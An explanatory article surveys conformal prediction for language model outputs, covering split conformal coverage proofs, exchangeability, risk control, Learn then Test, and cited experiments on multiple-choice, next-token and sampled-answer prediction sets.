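# Conformal prediction for free-form language model output

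## What conformal prediction is and why open text is hard for it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding how often a predictive model's output will be wrong. It returns a set of answers, called the prediction set, instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is. It does require labelled examples that were not used in training and that resemble the cases the model will be used on.

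Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) recount in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The original form, full conformal prediction, retrains the model once for every possible answer to every new question, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. In 2002, Papadopoulos and co-workers introduced split conformal prediction, which needs less computation because it trains the model once and sets some labelled data aside. Nearly all the work on language models starts from the split form.

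### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a model answers questions by choosing from a fixed list of options. The user has a calibration set of n labelled questions that the model never saw in training, and chooses an error level α, the failure rate they will tolerate. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly a candidate answer y fits a question x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
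2. Score the correct answer to each calibration question. This gives n numbers.
3. Sort them from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold. (The half-brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and return all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 10%. Then (99+1)(1−0.10) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, every answer with a model probability of at least 7% goes into the set. If the model spreads its probability over four options as 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the user gets three answers. If it puts 97% on one option, the user gets one. With fewer than nine calibration questions at α = 10%, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of scores. By convention, the set then includes every candidate, which is valid but uninformative.

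*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a short proof of coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. The proof is based on ranks. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, which brings the total to 100. Nobody can compute that score yet, because nobody knows the answer, but the proof only needs it to exist. If the new question is the same kind of draw as the other 99, and no two scores tie, then its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the sorted order. The set misses the correct answer only when the new score ranks 91st or higher, which is ten places out of 100, so coverage is exactly 90%.

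For general n, the same count gives a coverage of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties can raise coverage but not lower it. The count also shows why step 3 uses n+1. With 100 calibration questions, using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula gives the 91st smallest score instead, which raises coverage to 90.1%.

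This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores of pure random noise would produce valid sets, but those sets would be random samples of the answer list, large enough to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Coverage comes from the ranks, but the score determines whether the sets are small enough to be useful.

### Exchangeability

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test examples together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so the condition is weaker than the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data.

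Exchangeability is still easy to violate. A user who calibrates on trivia questions and then deploys the model on medical ones loses the guarantee, because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at every rank. Trying two models on the calibration set and keeping the one with the lower error there also loses the guarantee, though less obviously, because the calibration questions helped choose the score and the new question did not. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption unrealistic for many language applications, since most generation methods produce each word conditionally on the words before it. This objection is strongest when individual words are the data points. Treating a whole prompt and its answer as one data point avoids it, but the prompts met in use must still resemble the calibration prompts.

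### Three meanings of "90%"

The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all prompts and all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Coverage can therefore be lower than this average for some kinds of prompts, or for the particular calibration set the user drew.

The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it can hold overall while coverage is poor on some topics. For example, if the sets contain the right answer for 96% of prompts in nine tenths of the traffic and for 36% in the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. If the weak tenth is questions about drug interactions, the sets miss the right answer for 64% of them. Conditional coverage is a stronger property that rules this out by requiring coverage of at least 1−α within a given topic, group or level of difficulty. Its strongest form requires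 this for every individual input, which no method can achieve in general without further assumptions.

The other average is over calibration sets. A user draws only one, and may draw an unlucky one in which the questions were unusually easy, so that the threshold comes out too low for everything that follows. With 99 questions and α = 10%, coverage for a particular calibration set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and it tightens as the set grows. The two-level guarantee addresses this directly. (It also goes by PAC, for "probably approximately correct".) It has a second tolerance, δ, and can be written

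P( P(success | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts and the outer one is over calibration sets. With α and δ both at 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets lead to a system that fails on at most 10% of prompts, but the failure rate for the rest has no limit. Neither guarantee implies the other. With these numbers, the two-level version allows a failure rate of up to 19% when averaged over all calibration sets. Papers on language models use both guarantees, often with the same "90%" in the abstract, so it is worth checking which one a result refers to.

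### Two extensions

Coverage treats failure as all or nothing, but a summary can omit one key fact out of ten, or all ten. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, bounds the expected value of a loss instead. The user has a setting λ, where larger means more cautious, and a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as λ grows. With R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration examples, the user picks the smallest λ for which

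(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

In effect, the user assumes the next case will have the largest possible loss and chooses the least cautious setting that still meets the target. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 calibration questions at α = 10% allow nine misses. This puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score again, so split conformal prediction is a special case. The proof also carries over. If the user knew the new case's loss, they could choose a setting no more cautious than this one that kept the average loss over all n+1 cases within α. Exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss at that setting equal to that average, and extra caution cannot raise it. In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels missed, the same researchers measured an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

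The requirement that the loss never rise with caution rules out some losses for text, such as the share of a response's statements that are false. Deleting a doubtful but true statement raises that share. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a construction in which a loss that breaks the requirement has an expected value arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the requirement by deriving the guarantee from stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example changes the result little. Losses that meet the original requirement are one case of this. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that a finite grid of settings is also sufficient if the calibration set is large enough relative to the grid. For losses that do meet the requirement, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization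 of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid selection rule while still assuming only exchangeability.

The other extension, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), drops the restriction altogether. It treats the choice of settings as multiple hypothesis testing. The user lists candidate settings, each of which may combine several thresholds. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its true risk is above α, and the calibration data yield a p-value, a number that would rarely be small if the hypothesis were true. A simple formula for losses between 0 and 1 is exp(−2n(α−R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, and 1 otherwise. A setting that fails on 6% of 1,000 calibration prompts, against a target of 10%, gets a p-value of about 0.04. Tested alone at δ = 10%, it passes. If it is one of 20 settings, the Bonferroni correction divides δ by 20, which lowers the cutoff to 0.005,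 and the setting no longer passes. Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. It takes the settings in an order chosen beforehand, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first that does not pass. Both procedures give a two-level guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, every setting that passes has a true risk of at most α. The user can therefore choose the passing setting that gives the most useful output. The method assumes independent draws, which is stronger than exchangeability, and it gives no guarantee if no setting passes.

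### What open text breaks

When the answer can be any text instead of an option from a fixed list, step 4 is the first of the four steps to fail in practice. It requires the user to score every candidate answer, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can produce around 10^94 different strings of just twenty pieces. The theorem still holds, since the set of all strings below the threshold exists and has the promised coverage, but that set is too large to compute or read.

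Step 2 assumes that each question has one correct answer to score. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are all correct. The model divides its probability among these and many other wordings, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the fact. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that a score based on the total likelihood of every valid wording is intractable, and that earlier work often used multiple-choice questions instead for this reason. One way around the problem is to group sampled answers by meaning and treat the groups as the options, as in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026). Grouping has to be done with care because small differences between responses, such as a dropped "not", can change the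 meaning abruptly (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, *Conformal Language Modeling*, 2023).

Since no one can list every possible output, the user has to sample candidate answers from the model, up to a sampling budget. This limits the achievable coverage in a way that a fixed list of candidates does not. If twenty draws contain an acceptable answer for only 80% of prompts, no threshold applied to those draws can reach 90% coverage. Sampling also complicates calibration. When no draw for a calibration prompt is acceptable, there is no correct candidate to score, and, as *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out, the standard nonconformity score is undefined for that example.

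Open text also makes it harder to decide what counts as correct. With fixed options, an answer is correct if it matches the label, but with open text someone or something has to read the answer and judge it. Quach and colleagues formalise this judgement as an admission function A, which equals 1 when an answer is good enough for its prompt and 0 when it is not. In their example on X-ray reports, a generated report is acceptable if its findings match those of an expert radiologist. A prediction set then succeeds if it contains at least one answer y with A(y) = 1, rather than if it contains the label. The judge that applies the rule can be a person, a text-overlap metric or another model, and conformal prediction does not check its verdicts. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* points out that such criteria can accept incomplete or misleading answers. When that happens,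 a system can have 90% coverage but be right much less than 90% of the time.

Using a judge model's grades as the score causes a smaller, more technical problem with ties. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that grades from 0 to 10 with one decimal place. It can give at most 101 distinct grades, so many calibration examples tie. Coverage still holds, but the user cannot distinguish between answers with the same grade, and if the threshold falls on a common grade, the prediction set includes every answer with that grade.

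Researchers have responded to these difficulties in two main ways. One is to build the prediction set from sampled answers, so that the user receives several responses, at least one of which should be acceptable. The other is to take a single response and remove the parts most likely to be false until the rest meets the error level.

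## Tests on fixed choices: answer options and next words

Researchers can use split conformal prediction without modification when a language model chooses from a finite list. The two main cases are answering multiple-choice exam questions and predicting the next word in a sentence. In both, the user knows every candidate in advance and has a key that marks one as correct.

### The recipe for multiple choice

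The user gives the model a question with its options and records the model's raw score (its logit) for each option letter being the next output. To turn the logits into probabilities, the user raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. The nonconformity score of an option is again one minus its probability.

Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 3.0, 2.2, 1.0 and −0.5. The probabilities are then 62%, 28%, 8% and 2%, and the scores are 0.38, 0.72, 0.92 and 0.98. With 50 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.88, the prediction set contains A and B. If the model had assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers in calibration, the threshold might have been 0.95, and the set would also have included C.

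A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), scores an option by adding its probability to those of all other options that are at least as likely. Here B would score 0.90. APS tends to give larger sets on hard questions, and most work on next words uses it.

### An early test on LLaMA-13B

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to LLaMA-13B, an open model now several generations old. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, each with at least 100 questions. For each subject, they wrote ten prompts, each with a different example question, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half and repeated the split 100 times.

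Average coverage met the 90% target in all 16 subjects, but the sets were large, averaging from 2.4 of the four options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. A random score would include each option 90% of the time, for an average of 3.6 options. By that standard, the model's probabilities did essentially nothing to narrow the choice in formal logic, college chemistry and machine learning. At an 80% target, a random score would give an average of 3.2 options, which matches the results for formal logic and college chemistry.

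In every subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the prediction set was small. When the set contained a single option, that option was correct close to 90% of the time in most subjects, well above the model's overall accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest using set size as a filter, so that a disease-screening tool, for example, would send cases with large sets to a person. However, these results come from one model and benchmark, and marginal coverage does not guarantee any level of accuracy for single-option sets as a group.

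They also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability. A threshold from high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics, instead of the intended 90%. Coverage changed less between similar subjects, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology. The researchers could see the drop only because they had the answer key for business ethics. A change of topic was enough to lose the guarantee even with the same model, benchmark and question format, and prompts for open text can differ in many more ways.

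### Answer frequencies in place of probabilities

Many companies don't expose their commercial models' probabilities. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) could test GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on medical questions because OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for those models. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because the interface didn't return log-probabilities for them.

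The usual workaround is to ask the same question many times and use the share of responses that pick each option. Ye (2025) did this in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, with 20 samples per question on seven open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At α = 10%, average error rates were 8.8% to 9.1% on MMLU and 9.7% to 9.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. For the four models with reported set sizes, the sets averaged 2.0 to 2.9 options on MMLU and 6.0 to 7.9 on MMLU-Pro.

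Frequencies seem to lose little information compared with probabilities, at least for small models. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, computed an uncertainty measure from each and compared the two by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one. On MMLU, frequencies averaged 0.673 and probabilities 0.661 across six open models, and the gap was no larger on three other benchmarks. Neither signal was strong, since random guessing would score 0.5.

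Using frequencies instead of probabilities creates a problem when the correct option never appears in the samples. Its frequency is then zero and its score is 1, the worst possible. If this happens on more than about α of the calibration questions, the threshold rises to 1 and every option qualifies. The user can still return all four options of a multiple-choice question, which is valid though useless, but can't do this with open text because there is no fixed list of answers.

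*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) builds prediction sets only from answers the model has sampled. The method ranks the distinct answers to a question by frequency and calibrates how many of the top-ranked answers to include. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, with ten samples per question and a 90% target, the sets averaged 1.11 options and contained the correct one only 83.8% of the time. On 15.2% of the questions, even 20 samples never produced the correct option, so no threshold could have raised coverage above 84.8%.

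Mouzouni restores the guarantee by adding to the set a flag that means the answer may lie outside the sample. Counting the flag as a success raises coverage to 98.0%, but the flag appeared on 88.6% of the questions, including many that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten. The flag is therefore nearly useless for deciding which individual answers to check.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses the same construction for multiple-choice and open questions, except that it groups samples by option letter in the first and by meaning in the second. The ranks and thresholds work the same way in both, so the multiple-choice results are good evidence that calibration behaves as the theory predicts on real model outputs. However, these results don't show how well grouping by meaning or the judge works, because multiple-choice samples can be grouped by option letter and graded with the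 answer key without error.

### Set size when models are nearly always right

Researchers often treat set size as a measure of uncertainty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard interpretation, in which several labels mean the model is uncertain, one label means it is confident, and an empty set means the input is too unusual to classify.

In Ye's results at α = 40%, three of the four models averaged fewer than one option per set on MMLU, so some sets must have been empty, even though the questions came from the same subjects as the calibration questions. This happens because, when a model is right more than 60% of the time and the user tolerates 40% failures, the threshold falls until it excludes even the top answer on the less certain questions. Ye recommends α near 40% as a good balance because sets there average about one option, but the measured error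 rate at that setting was 39%, which few users would accept.

With stronger models and a stricter α, the sets stop varying in size. Mouzouni also tested models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems where the model writes a number and a program checks it. At α = 10%, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small all returned exactly one answer to every problem. Once a model's most frequent answer is right more than 90% of the time, the set doesn't need a second answer to meet a 90% target. Set size then doesn't show which models are better or which problems they get wrong. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and stronger models should reach this point on more benchmarks.

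A user could set α = 1% to make the sets vary again. But GPT-4.1 never produced the correct number in 20 attempts on 2.4% of the GSM8K problems, so no method that builds sets from those samples could reach 99% coverage.

Small sets built from sampled answers can also be misleading. On MMLU, the sets for GPT-4.1-nano averaged 1.17 options, barely more than the 1.11 for GPT-4.1, but they contained the correct option only 71.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for GPT-4.1. The smaller model mostly gave the same answer each time it was sampled, even when that answer was wrong. Settings also affect set size. Mouzouni ran GPT-5 mini without extended thinking and with a tight output limit, and its sets averaged 1.59 options on MMLU, more than those for the older GPT-4.1. Changing the model or its settings therefore requires calibrating the threshold again.

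Average set size also doesn't show how the sizes are distributed. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports two scores that gave Llama-3.1-8B 95% coverage on MMLU. RAPS, a version of APS that penalises long sets, averaged 2.60 options and returned more than one on 78% of questions. The paper's new score, designed to return single options as often as possible, averaged 2.63 but returned more than one on only 54%. The new score would be much better for someone who can only act on a single answer.

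Set size was a weak warning sign in the medical tests by Machcha and colleagues. When GPT-4.1-mini removed the most important clue from each question, set sizes rose only slightly. Adding an "abstain" option to the answer list raised them far more. Human reviewers checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician should hold back from answering 38 of them, but Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38. Set size depends on how a model spreads its probability over the options, and that probability can be just as concentrated when the question no longer contains enough information to answer it.

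### Prediction sets for the next word

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (word or word piece) in its vocabulary. Predicting the next word is therefore a multiple-choice question with tens or hundreds of thousands of options.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, is a popular way of generating text that already uses something like a prediction set. It keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9, and draws the next word from that group. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested whether a group with p = 0.9 contains the actual next word 90% of the time. They ran OPT models, an older open family, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that it did not. The models were overconfident, especially when they seemed most certain, and moderately more so in the larger models.

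Their remedy, conformal nucleus sampling, replaces p with a calibrated value. For each calibration word, they added up the model's probabilities from the most likely word down to the word that came next. This sum is the APS score, and they used the conformal threshold on it as the new p. They set a separate p for each of ten bands of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The change made almost no difference to the quality of the generated text on two automatic metrics.

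Consecutive words are not exchangeable, but Ravfogel and colleagues defend using them in two ways. First, a theorem applies to sequences whose distant parts are nearly independent, though with some loss of coverage that is hard to calculate. Second, when they used only one word per sentence, the thresholds were about the same.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, instead recalibrate at every word. They store the model's internal state and the nonconformity score for each word in the calibration texts. Before the model produces each new word, they find the 100 stored states closest to its current one and compute a threshold from their scores, giving closer matches more weight. The coverage bound becomes 1−α minus a penalty for how much the stored cases differ from the new one. Nobody can calculate that penalty in practice,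 and the weights depend on the data in a way that the original proof doesn't allow. The measured coverage therefore matters more than the bound.

In translation from German and Japanese into English, with a 90% target, coverage ranged from about 83% to 91%. The sets averaged between 16% and 38% of the vocabulary, which is thousands of candidates for a single word. The sets from conformal nucleus sampling contained at least 94% of the vocabulary.

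Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that standard APS produced an average of 847 candidate tokens per prediction set on Gemma-2B, a small open model. They report reducing this to 4.3 by removing unlikely tokens and sharpening the probabilities, but they chose the amount of sharpening on the calibration data, which voids the coverage guarantee. Sharpening alone lowered coverage to 76%. A properly calibrated threshold would have kept coverage near 90% for any amount of sharpening fixed in advance, so the calibration was probably faulty and the 4.3 figure deserves little weight.

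### Why covering each word does not cover the answer

In one of Kotla and Kotla's examples, the prediction set for the word after "The capital of France is" was "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". All four are reasonable next words, but the basic difficulty is that three of them leave open which city the model will name. After "the", for example, the model could still write "city of Lyon".

Errors also add up over an answer. If each of 20 words has a 10% chance of falling outside its set, and the misses are independent, all 20 sets contain the right word only 12% of the time. Without independence, there may be no guarantee, because the 20 failure rates add up to 200%. To guarantee 90% for the whole sequence, the user would need α = 0.5% for each word, which means much larger sets. Even then, the guarantee would only be that the right sequence can be built from the sets, not that the model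 writes it. With four candidates at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible sequences.

Measuring coverage of the next word also requires a reference text. Ulmer and colleagues could measure it only by giving the model the correct translation up to each point and checking whether the set contained the next word. When the model writes freely, its wording soon departs from the reference, and there is no longer a single correct next word. A good paraphrase would count as many misses, and a translation that dropped only the word "not" would count as one miss even though its meaning was reversed. For these reasons, most methods for open text score and judge whole answers or the claims within them.

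## Proofs and tests for sets of sampled answers with a stopping rule

When nobody can list every possible answer, a user can sample answers from the model until the set probably includes an acceptable one, but it is hard to know when to stop. Quach and colleagues proposed Conformal Language Modeling, a way to calibrate this decision, and later researchers have used it as their baseline.

### Why a fixed number of samples is inefficient

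Suppose each of the model's answers is acceptable with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that k answers are all unacceptable is then 0.7^k. Six samples leave an 11.8% chance of failure and seven leave 8.2%, so seven are enough for 90% coverage. In general, if each sample succeeds with probability p, 1−α coverage requires ⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉ samples.

Real prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose that p is 0.6 for half of them and 0.05 for the other half. The average, 0.325, is slightly higher than before, but seven samples now fail on 35% of prompts. They almost always succeed on the easy half and fail on 70% of the hard half. A user who takes the same number of samples for every prompt needs 32 to reach 90% coverage. A user who could tell easy prompts from hard ones could reach 90% with five samples for each easy prompt and 33 for each hard one, an average of 19 per prompt.

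p is unknown for a new prompt, so a practical method has to use some signal to estimate whether it has sampled enough answers. It then has to use labelled prompts to correct for errors in that signal.

### The algorithm

Conformal Language Modeling builds the prediction set one answer at a time.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below a quality threshold.
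3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if the score reaches the stopping threshold.
5. If not, go back to step 1, unless the sampling budget has run out.

Quach and colleagues measure quality by the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

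The experiments compare several scores for the set. FIRST-K is the number of answers in the set. The baseline uses FIRST-K without the two discard rules, so it takes the same number of samples for every prompt. MAX is the highest quality of any answer in the set, so sampling stops at the first answer whose quality passes the threshold. SUM adds up the qualities, so several mediocre answers can also stop the sampling.

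The set succeeds if the admission function A, the rule for judging whether an answer is good enough, accepts at least one answer in it. The method gives a two-level guarantee:

P( P(some y in the set has A(y) = 1 | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

### Calibrating three thresholds together

Split conformal prediction sets one threshold, but this algorithm has three, and they interact. A stricter quality threshold, for example, might discard the only acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues therefore use *Learn then Test*, which treats each combination of thresholds as a setting to test.

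The user samples the full budget of answers for every calibration prompt and has the judge label them all. They can then replay the algorithm under any setting and count the prompts for which the set contains no acceptable answer. The p-value for a setting is

p = P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of failures ),

which is the probability of seeing so few failures among n prompts if the true failure rate were exactly α.

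Suppose there are 200 calibration prompts, α is 10% and δ is 5%. A failure rate of 10% would produce 20 failures on average. A setting passes if it has at most 12 failures, since 12 give a p-value of 0.032 and 13 give 0.057. The simpler formula for general losses in *Learn then Test* would give 0.53 for 12 failures, so the binomial version is much more likely to accept a good setting.

With ten candidate values for each threshold there are 1,000 settings, and the Bonferroni correction would allow a setting at most five failures. To avoid this, Quach and colleagues use Pareto testing, which first runs all the settings on a separate set of labelled prompts. It discards any setting that another one beats on both failures and cost, and orders the rest from most to least likely to meet the target. Fixed-sequence testing on the 200 prompts then goes down this list at the full 5% level. With invented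 numbers, the results might be:

| Setting, in testing order | Failures out of 200 | p-value | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.001 | 9.1 |
| B | 10 | 0.008 | 6.4 |
| C | 12 | 0.032 | 4.8 |
| D | 13 | 0.057 | 4.5 |
| E | 11 | not tested | 4.2 |

Settings A, B and C pass, and the user would choose C because it gives the smallest sets. E would have passed on its own, with a p-value of 0.017, but the procedure stops at D, the first setting that doesn't pass.

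Quach and colleagues define cost as half the average set size plus half the average share of wasted samples, meaning those drawn after an acceptable answer had appeared. Set size can reach 20, while the wasted share never exceeds 1, so the choice depends mostly on set size.

### Why the guarantee holds

Each calibration prompt is either a success or a failure. Answers to the same prompt may depend on one another, but the prompts are independent, so the number of failures at a given setting follows a binomial distribution. If a setting's true failure rate is above α, low counts are even less likely than the p-value formula gives, so the setting has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or lower.

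A setting is bad if its true failure rate is above α. The procedure cannot pass any bad setting without passing the first bad one in the testing order, and it passes that one with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every setting that passes has a true failure rate of at most α. Because this guarantee covers all the passing settings at once, the user can reuse the calibration prompts to find the most efficient of them.

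The proof requires independent prompts, so it does not cover conversations where each prompt depends on the last. It also relies on the judge's labels. Quach and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the judge is too strict, because every answer such a judge accepts really is acceptable, so the true failure rate cannot be higher than the measured one. This argument does not apply to a judge who is too lenient, because some of the answers that judge accepts are not acceptable.

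With 200 prompts and α = 10%, the two-level guarantee allows only 12 failures, whereas conformal risk control would allow 19 because it only has to meet the target on average over calibration sets.

### Experiments on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in 2023, using models that are now far out of date. In the first task, a small image-to-text model wrote chest X-ray reports. A report was acceptable if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. In the second, a model with about three billion parameters summarised news articles, and a summary needed a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human-written one. In the third, LLaMA-13B answered questions from TriviaQA, and an answer had to match a reference answer exactly.

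The experiments used a sampling budget of 20 and a δ of 5%. Each task had 100 trials, and each trial used 10% of the data to order the settings, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. The testing share was about 1,500 to 3,100 prompts, far more than the 200 in the example above.

The average failure rate did not exceed the target on any task. It was only slightly below the target for the versions that used the model's probabilities or removed duplicates, so these versions were not much more cautious than necessary.

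On TriviaQA, MAX and SUM sets were less than half the size of FIRST-K sets, averaged over error levels. On the tasks with longer outputs, FIRST-K's sets were about as small as the others, but MAX generally wasted fewer samples than SUM or FIRST-K. A version of FIRST-K that removed duplicates also had sets of about the same size as the others but still drew too many samples. Removing duplicates therefore seems to explain much of the reduction in set size, while the model's probabilities mainly help decide when to stop.

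These results cover only error levels that the models could reach. The lowest level is the share of prompts with no acceptable answer in 20 samples. The highest is the failure rate of always returning the first answer, since a user who tolerates more errors than that doesn't need a set.

### Predicting the number of samples from the prompt

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) choose the number of samples before the model writes anything. Their method, generative prediction sets (GPS), uses the formula from the toy case, with an estimate in place of the unknown p.

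For each calibration prompt, the user records K, the position of the first acceptable answer. If no answer within the budget is acceptable, K is the budget plus one. A predictor trained on separate prompts estimates p, the probability that a sampled answer is acceptable, and ⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉ gives a first guess at the number of samples needed. The nonconformity score is the amount by which K exceeds this guess, or zero if it doesn't. Split conformal prediction then gives a single correction to add to every guess.

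Suppose α is 10%, the budget is 25 samples and the correction is two. A prompt with an estimated p of 0.6 gets 3 + 2 = 5 samples, and one with 0.3 gets 7 + 2 = 9. A prompt with 0.05 would need 45 + 2 = 47, which is over budget, so the method abstains. The only new step in the proof is to observe that k samples include an acceptable answer exactly when K is at most k. Covering the answer then reduces to covering the single number K, which the usual rank argument does.

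Shahrokhi and colleagues compared GPS with Conformal Language Modeling using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. GPS gives only a marginal guarantee, so they lowered its α until it also met the two-level guarantee. With 330 calibration problems, they had to run GPS at α = 6.6% to meet a 10% target.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini found a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling found no valid thresholds for α below 20%, and found them in every trial only once α reached 25%. It answers either every prompt or none, depending on the calibration set. GPS can abstain on individual prompts, so it returned some sets at stricter error levels. The better of its two predictors used the internal state of Phi-2, a small open model, because OpenAI doesn't expose GPT-4o mini's. At α = 30% and above, where both methods rarely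 abstained, their sets were similar in size.

Abstentions count as successes in these results, because abstaining formally means returning every possible string, one of which must be acceptable. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, GPS had 96% coverage at a 10% error target, but it abstained on 84% of tasks. It returned a set with a working program on 12% of tasks and a set without one on 4%. So when GPS didn't abstain, about a quarter of its sets had no working program, even though it met its guarantee. Conformal Language Modeling found no valid thresholds on this benchmark at any error level from 10% to 50%.

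GPS can also draw all its samples in one batch, which is faster on modern hardware, and the user knows in advance how much compute it will need. But it then can't stop early when the first answer looks good.

### Reducing the number of answers to label

Conformal Language Modeling needs a label for every sampled answer, because a stricter setting might discard the first acceptable answer and keep a later one. With 600 calibration X-rays and 20 reports for each, a radiologist would have to check 12,000 reports. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number by calibrating the steps one after another.

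The method first samples answers until a score passes a threshold. A diversity filter then rebuilds the set from these samples, starting with a random answer and repeatedly adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. Finally, a quality filter rebuilds the set again, adding answers in order of quality. Each step adds answers one at a time until it reaches its own threshold. Calibrating a step only requires knowing how far it must go to reach the first acceptable answer, so the judge can stop checking answers there.

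Split conformal prediction sets each threshold using a separate part of the calibration data. The filters are calibrated only on prompts for which the previous step produced an acceptable answer. The final set succeeds if the sampling finds an acceptable answer and neither filter removes all such answers, so its success rate is the product of the three steps' success rates. For an overall α of 30%, Kladny and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 24.8% for sampling and 3.5% for each filter, since 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 = 0.70.

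They compared the two methods at this error level with 600 calibration prompts and a budget of 20, repeating each test 300 times. In the table, "CLM" is Conformal Language Modeling, "SGF" is sequential greedy filtering, and a failed calibration is one that produced no usable thresholds.

| Task | Answers labelled per calibration prompt (CLM / SGF) | Average answers per set (CLM / SGF) | Failed calibrations (CLM / SGF) |
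|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports | 20.0 / 4.2 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 24% / 20% |
| News summaries | 20.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 2% / 6% |
| TriviaQA | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 0% / 0% |

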